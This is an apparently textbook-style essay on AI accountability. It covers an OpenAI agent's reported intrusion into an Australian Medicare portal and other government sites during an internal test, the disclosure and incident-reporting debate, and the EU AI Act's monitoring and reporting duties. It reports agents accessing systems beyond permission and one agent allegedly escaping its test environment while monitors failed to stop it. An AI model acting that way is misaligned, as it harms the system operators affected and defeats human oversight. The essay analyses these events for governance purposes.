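OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email, using an inbox set up for the notices that security researchers routinely send when they find a flaw in an organisation's software. The email said that an OpenAI model had found a weakness, recommended that the responsible team investigate, offered a briefing, and closed with "Best,". TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes the inbox as legitimate for an ordinary person who finds a flaw, but an odd choice for a company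 reporting what its own model had done.

Someone who finds a security flaw should warn the system's owner. A company whose agent has used the flaw to get in should also explain what the agent was doing there, why nobody stopped it, and what the company will change. The email did not hide the central fact that the model was OpenAI's and had read internal files. But it gave the security team a technical fault to repair and no obvious reason to telephone the prime minister's office.

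OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained this choice to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC, he said his colleagues had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Contacting them first was sensible, but Kwon accepted that OpenAI should also have contacted ministers.

### A forum without a rule

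The United States had no law requiring companies such as OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026), although the EU's AI Act may require a report to European authorities. Australia was still considering its own reporting requirement. This left a gap in accountability, which can be located using the four questions that Cooper and colleagues drew from Bovens's definition of the term.

OpenAI is fairly clearly accountable, because it both built the agent and put it to work. But the company's first statement said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Both descriptions focus on what the machine did, which makes it easier for people to blame the machine. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later rejected that excuse, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".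 Nissenbaum had made the same point about blaming the bullet. Services Australia also bears some responsibility, since it ran an outdated portal and was slow to read its mail.

Accountability here covers the intrusion and the late notice. Kwon apologised for both, telling the committee that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response "was not good enough".

The question of whom OpenAI should answer to was settled only after the incident, as one body after another took an interest. Albanese called Altman and set up a taskforce. The joint select committee on AI, which was already holding an inquiry, came closest to being a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could question OpenAI in public and pass judgement. Information Age reports that its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, according to The Straits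 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

None of these bodies had punished the company by the end of November. In September Albanese had said that "there will obviously be legal consequences". In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Only California's attorney general was then seeking a penalty. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over a series of incidents. His complaint mentions the Australian websites, but any civil penalties would be for breaches of Californian law.

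There was no agreement on the circumstances in which OpenAI owed an account, how soon it was due, or how detailed it should be. Kwon said the company had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions". Without an agreed standard, a company sets its own deadline and learns whether it was acceptable when people object.

### What the government could check

At the hearing, Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The government therefore depended on the company even to learn that a breach had occurred.

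Once Services Australia knew, it could check some of what OpenAI had told it. Its staff tested the portal and confirmed the weakness, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records, which is credible because the portal doesn't hold any.

On 24 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles said that OpenAI's contacts with three more Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. But the tabled documents record that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's later written account added that agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, and that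 a model had inferred hidden details of a fire database in New South Wales. By the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Marles probably passed on the best information he had, but he reassured the public too early.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no further Australian incidents. The company had searched about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No parliamentary committee could repeat such a search, even if it had the records. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government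 systems. He may well be right, but the committee could not repeat that review either and had only his statement to rely on.

The Californian lawsuit suggests that how much OpenAI discloses may depend on who is asking. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If they are accurate, investigators heard of about three times as many incidents as the public.

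Even a cooperative witness may not know the answer. Kwon had come to explain the email to Services Australia, but he was unsure of a minor detail about it. Aaron Violi, a member of parliament, asked him whether staff had used AI to write it. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. A few days later, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text.

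### Partial notice early, or complete notice late

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, told the broadcaster ABC that the government expects such a report to be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The first two requirements conflict, because a company can almost always make a report more complete by sending it later. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected.

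There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI was searching billions of agent runs, which will flag many contacts that turn out to be harmless. If every AI company reported every suspicion, agencies would soon get too many false alarms, as nurses did with the first sepsis alarm, and might stop reading the notices. A mistaken report could also lead an agency to shut down a public service unnecessarily.

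However, the delay put Services Australia at risk. While OpenAI investigated, the portal still had a weakness that the agency did not know about and that someone with worse intentions could have found. The agency was making repairs by 14 September, four days after the email. If OpenAI had written within 48 hours of 12 August and the agency had again taken five days to confirm the problem, it would have confirmed it by 19 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The agency might also have supplied some of the missing facts, since a website's operator can check its records of what a visitor did.

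The report was still incomplete after the delay. The email was five paragraphs long and offered supporting evidence "as available", and OpenAI was still adding incidents to its account weeks later.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by sending the warning first and the explanation later, in stages. The warning only has to identify the system, the date and the suspected access, and name someone who will answer questions. To limit false alarms, the company could wait to send it until it has good evidence that its agent entered a system without permission, and keep investigating if all it has is an odd record. OpenAI probably had good evidence by 12 August, by which time its security team had documented the incident.

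OpenAI now accepts most of this. Kwon told the committee that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and the company wrote in its apology that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but the company was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one case can't show how it will behave when attention has moved on. Orr said that Anthropic, which had not yet had to notify the authorities in Australia, would do so "within a matter of days, or sooner".

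### A test on the live internet

The captioning system, the sepsis alarm, the face search and the chatbot had all reached users when they failed, but the Australian agent ran on an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had no customers and no other organisation had deployed it, so a law whose duties begin when a company sells or releases a system would not have applied to it.

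Uber's car in Tempe was also under test, but Arizona knew that such cars were on its roads and could have demanded a permit. Services Australia did not know that it was part of an experiment. The agent was in the open world because it could reach websites that other people ran and relied on. The evaluation was called internal, which described who would see the results, but it could still affect those people.

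As far as the public record shows, nobody was supervising the agent as it ran, since OpenAI found the intrusion by going through old records. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it should not. The Californian complaint alleges that such detection was not enough on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Vasquez could have stopped the car at any moment but had no warning, whereas OpenAI, if the allegation is right, was warned promptly but was slow to act.

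Legislators have begun to look at this stage of development. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including a lack of controls on training and internal use and a lack of mandatory incident reporting. Australia's government wants companies to maintain security controls throughout development as well as after release.

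Australia's proposed rules would cover companies that wish to operate in the country, which gives it leverage over OpenAI. A foreign developer with no business there could run the same test and ignore the rules. The parliamentary committee suggests that companies that train models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, but this would depend on other governments' cooperation.

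### What Australia plans to require

Australia had started planning to require AI companies to report "rogue" incidents before the Medicare breach became public. On 18 September, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described draft national standards that included this requirement. The prime minister's office seems to have learned of the breach the next day.

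On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, the review recommends that the government consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour (actions that a system's developers or users did not intend) and cyber incidents involving agents. The government also announced a new regulator for the most advanced models. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report incidents rapidly, refuse independent evaluation or neglect security.

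Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes another recommendation, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could be guilty if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. To decide what was reasonable, a court would need to know what the company had already learned about how its agents fail. A company that had never investigated might then look less guilty than one that had, unless the law treats a failure to investigate as unreasonable in itself.

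Reporting creates a similar problem. If regulators punish companies on the basis of their own reports, a company has a strong reason to stay silent about an incident that nobody else has noticed. The parliamentary committee addresses this in its final report, published in November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not penalise a company using what it had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

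This is a sensible bargain if independent investigation is possible. In the Medicare case, most of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records, so a regulator that could not use the company's report might have had little other evidence. The committee also recommends embedded evaluators, outside experts with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. They could notice an incident before the company decided whether to report it. The government has promised independent evaluation, but has not said whether evaluators would have that kind of access.

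In September, Charlton expected the government to introduce a bill before the end of the year. By November, the government planned to announce further details by the end of the year and bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. It still has to define which companies the law covers, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means.

A reporting rule also has to specify when the deadline starts. OpenAI reported 83 days after the event, but a deadline that ran from the event would have passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. It reported at least 29 days after its internal record. If the deadline started only when a company finished validating the facts, OpenAI might have met it, but a company could then postpone the deadline indefinitely by investigating slowly.

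## The EU AI Act: duties that continue after a system is released

OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion at least 29 days after its own security team had recorded it, and the delay broke no Australian law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The developer must also state how accurate the system is, make it possible for people to oversee it, and collect evidence on its performance for as long as it is in use.

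The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them until December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work in practice.

### High-risk systems and who is responsible for them

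A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a regulated product. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system built for a listed use is high-risk unless it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people. Annex I lists European product-safety laws. An AI system that is a product covered by certain of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

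If companies offered the following systems in the EU, the Act would probably treat them like this.

| System | Status | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk (employment) | 2 December 2027 |
| Police face search | High-risk (biometrics) | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for systems already in use |
| Sepsis alarm | High-risk (medical device) | 2 August 2028 |
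| Self-driving car | Mainly under vehicle safety law | Set by that law |
| General chatbot | Not high-risk in ordinary use, but separate duties for the model | None |
| Photograph captioning | Not high-risk | None |

Most duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the *provider*. The deployer has to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. A deployer that substantially changes a high-risk system, or gives a general tool a high-risk purpose, takes over the developer's duties.

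### One hiring tool under the Act

A small company might sell a tool for scoring job applications, which a supermarket chain uses to choose whom to interview. To test the tool, experts read 2,000 applications and decide which applicants are suitable. Half of the applicants have taken a long career break, for example to raise children.

| | No career break | Long career break |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
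| Suitable applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Applicants the tool recommends | 500 | 150 |
| Recommended applicants who are suitable | 400 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Suitable applicants the tool rejects | 100 (20%) | 130 (52%) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |

Articles 13 and 15 require the developer to state the tool's accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, "when appropriate", the tool's performance for specific groups. The developer could truthfully report that the tool is 82% accurate overall, that it is slightly more accurate for people with career breaks than for those without, and that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups. The chain would still not learn that the tool rejects more than half of the suitable people with career breaks.

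Article 14 requires the company to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its scores, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the chain to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppose it assigns a recruiter to check the 650 applicants whom the tool recommends. She can catch the 130 unsuitable ones, but she never sees the 230 suitable people whom the tool rejected. To find any of them, she would have to read rejected applications, about one in six of which comes from a suitable person.

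The Act is stricter about systems that identify people by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although European or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate.

Once the tool is on sale, Article 72 requires the company to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" throughout the tool's lifetime, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan for*. The purpose of this monitoring, under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, is to find out whether the tool needs immediate correction or preventive action. If the company has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall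 the tool and to inform deployers.

Much of the data has to come from the chain, which knows how the people it hired have performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The company could solve part of this problem by including a regular check of rejected applications in its instructions. The Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the amendment, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on hiring tools begin. A voluntary template lets companies fit their plans to their own products, but a company could also write a plan that tracks only the applicants who were hired.

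Applicants also have some rights. The chain must tell them that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask the chain to explain the tool's role in the decision if the rejection seriously affects them. Applicants can also complain to the supervising authority. But an explanation given to one applicant would not reveal the pattern in the table. An equality body is more likely to find it because it can obtain the company's documentation through the authority.

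### When the hiring tool causes a serious incident

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm the Act lists. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of European law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool is unlikely to cause death, but it may breach these rights by discriminating. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* summarises the deadlines that Article 73 sets for reporting serious incidents.

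| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The developer must report sooner if it has already established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the 15 days start when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

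Suppose the chain reviews a sample of rejected applications on 1 March 2028. It finds that the tool rejects suitable people with career breaks much more often than others, that most of them are women, and that this is probably unlawful discrimination. The chain must tell the company immediately, and the company has until 16 March to report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Applicants may live in several countries, and if nobody can tell where the incident occurred, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to the law firm Freshfields.

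The first report may be incomplete. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, explains that the company must then investigate promptly, and that the draft guidance forbids changes to the tool that could affect the analysis unless the company informs the authorities. This matters because fixing a software fault may also destroy the evidence of what caused it. Within seven days of the report, the authority can order measures such as a recall.

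All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the pattern. If the chain never looks at rejected applications and the company never asks it to, neither will become aware of an incident, and the 15-day period will not start.

### What applies now

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. Several duties still apply from their original dates, and the amendment added new bans.

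| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking for older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III |
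| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices and toys |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter of the Act that contains Articles 72 and 73, so the monitoring and incident reporting duties have formally applied since August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category do not take effect until December 2027. It is hard to see whom the two articles could bind before then.

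In the meantime, the supermarket chain must still comply with discrimination law and European data protection law. The latter restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, so the chain could not let the tool reject people without safeguards.

### For and against the delay

The EU delayed mainly because it was not ready itself. Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Both the standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were late. Without standards, the maker of the hiring tool would have had to guess what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the Act, and might have had to repeat the work when a standard appeared. In a country without a working authority, it would have had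 nobody to send its incident reports to.

Negotiators agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026, after talks failed in April. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls it the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. The delay is hardest to justify for the simplest duties. A supermarket chain does not need a European standard to keep records, train a recruiter or count how many applicants it rejects from each group. Applicants will wait 16 months longer for these protections, and more employers will probably adopt such tools in that time.

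The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A company that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The maker of the hiring tool could release it in November 2027 and sell it for years. If the company later discovered the problem with career breaks, it would have a financial reason to choose a minor repair over a thorough redesign, because the redesign would bring the tool under the Act and the repair might not.

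Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers. A deadline for those systems too would have let the EU wait for its standards without exempting old products indefinitely.

### General-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately because they have so many possible uses. The developer of such a model has to document it and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand its abilities and limits. If the hiring tool were built on one of these models, its maker could therefore ask the developer for more than a benchmark score.

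Developers of the largest models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice specifies deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

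These duties might not have covered the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, even if the portal had been European. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, and the agent's run could be described as either.

The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can demand explanations and access to a system, inspect a company's premises and order it to preserve its records. To compel cooperation, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It must also publish its decisions on violations. The office is therefore a forum with every power that Bovens's definition mentions. It may still be slow, because when a national authority asks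 it to act against a company, it has up to four months to say whether it will.

### What the law leaves open

The developer chooses the accuracy measure, since Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. This choice can determine whether a system looks fair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) illustrates this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. An auditing program confirmed both claims, since each side had used a different definition of fairness. The hiring tool has the same problem. Its recommendations are equally reliable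 for both groups, but it wrongly rejects one group much more often.

The developer also has wide discretion over which groups to compare. It has to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which suggests comparing people by sex, ethnicity, age and disability. The Act does not mention career breaks. Even the obvious comparisons may require data that a company doesn't normally hold, such as applicants' ethnicity. The amendment lets both developers and deployers use such sensitive data to look for bias when other data would not be enough, provided that they protect it and delete it afterwards. The provision does not oblige deployers, such as the supermarket chain, to look for bias.

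A deployer may not hear about every failure that the developer discovers. Article 20 requires the developer to inform deployers when it has reason to think that the system violates the Act. If the developer decides that rejecting 52% of suitable applicants with career breaks is regrettable but lawful, it could argue that Article 20 does not require it to tell deployers. The instructions for use must cover known risks, but the Act does not say how soon the developer must revise them after learning of a new one.

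The amendment is more explicit about companies that turn another developer's system into a high-risk one. The original developer must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes" and give them technical access for testing. This information is very close to what Nushi and colleagues want developers to know and share. However, the original developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

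Developers have commercial reasons to say little about their systems' weaknesses. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that documenting them gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them. As with Australia's proposed offence, a company that never investigates may be better off than one that does. The Act partly counters this by covering foreseeable risks as well as known ones, but an authority would have to show that the company should have foreseen a problem it never looked for.

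The Act is also vague about what would prove that human oversight works. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but experiments have repeatedly found that people who can correct a system often fail to do so. The chain could test its recruiter by mixing 50 applications with known answers into her normal work and counting how many of the tool's errors she corrects. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such a test, so a company might satisfy an inspector with a job description, a training certificate and an override button.

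Guidelines and standards could settle some of these questions. The Commission must issue guidelines on the articles about accuracy, information and oversight, but the amendment sets no date for them. It must also explain by August 2027 how the Act fits with product-safety law. Until then, developers of hiring tools will have to interpret the requirements themselves. They will also check their own compliance before sale, because the Act provides for outside assessment only for the biometric systems in Annex III.

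### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often companies already do what such laws require. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from its 1,365 records, leaving out scams, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with monitoring. A program then searched the reports for words and other signs of monitoring, incident reporting, recalls and similar measures.

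In 77.1% of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators discovered 95% of the incidents, while the companies' own monitoring discovered only 24. The study rated 87.5% of those 24 as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. It concluded that internal monitoring may be the most useful step a company can take.

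The 77.1% figure does not show that companies broke the law. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, and the sample was not limited to systems the Act would classify as high-risk. The program was also run on public reports, not company files. A journalist writing about a biased hiring tool will rarely mention whether its maker kept a monitoring plan, so the program could easily miss a plan that existed. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect poor reporting, and they have not yet compared the program's output with the judgements of legal experts.

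The comparison between 87.5% and 5.3% is weaker still because it is partly circular. The study judged whether a company had complied with Article 72 by looking for words about monitoring and checking how the incident had come to light. If internal monitoring had found the incident, that counted as evidence of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for using one quantity to help define the other.

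The study also argues that the result is consistent across two independent frameworks, the AI Act and a voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its percentages imply that 45 of the 480 incidents (9.4%) were fully or partly compliant with Article 72. It gives exactly the same share for continuous monitoring under the American framework, so the two results probably rest on much the same evidence.

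The study acknowledges another weakness in the 95% figure, that a failure a company finds and quietly corrects will seldom enter a public database. Suppose companies discovered 1,000 failures themselves and outsiders discovered 500, but the database contained only 24 of the companies' discoveries and 456 of the outsiders'. Outsiders would account for 95% of the failures in the database, even though companies had found two thirds of all failures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about reports of self-driving car crashes. The number of crashes doesn't show whose cars are safer unless we also know how many miles each company drove.

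The study does support the more modest conclusion that the public can rarely tell from news reports whether a company was monitoring its system. The Act may not change this much. A monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which goes to authorities and assessment bodies but which companies do not have to publish. Researchers who repeated the study in 2030 with the same method might find little evidence of monitoring even if every company complied.

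### Compensation and independent audits

An incident report may lead to a fine or a recall, but it does not compensate the person who was harmed. Europeans seeking compensation will often rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it controls the software's updates and fails to supply one needed to keep the product safe.

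The directive addresses the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complicated system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties have been delayed, a patient harmed by a faulty sepsis alarm cannot yet use a breach of them to establish a defect, although breaches of medical device law may serve the same purpose.

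The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a lost chance of a job. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people in that position by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

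A rejected applicant can still sue the supermarket chain for discrimination. Under European law, once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to get because they are mostly in the employer's records. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice turned down, had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. However, the ruling allowed a court to take into account the company's refusal to give any information.

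Illinois chose to rely partly on independent audits, which are due to begin in 2028. An audit could find a problem before anyone sued or reported an incident, but its value depends on what the auditor may see and has to check. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company's own staff can usually examine everything, while outside researchers can often only try inputs and observe the results. An auditor who could compare any groups of applicants might discover how the hiring tool treats people with career breaks, but one who only had to check the stated accuracy of 82% would pass the tool.
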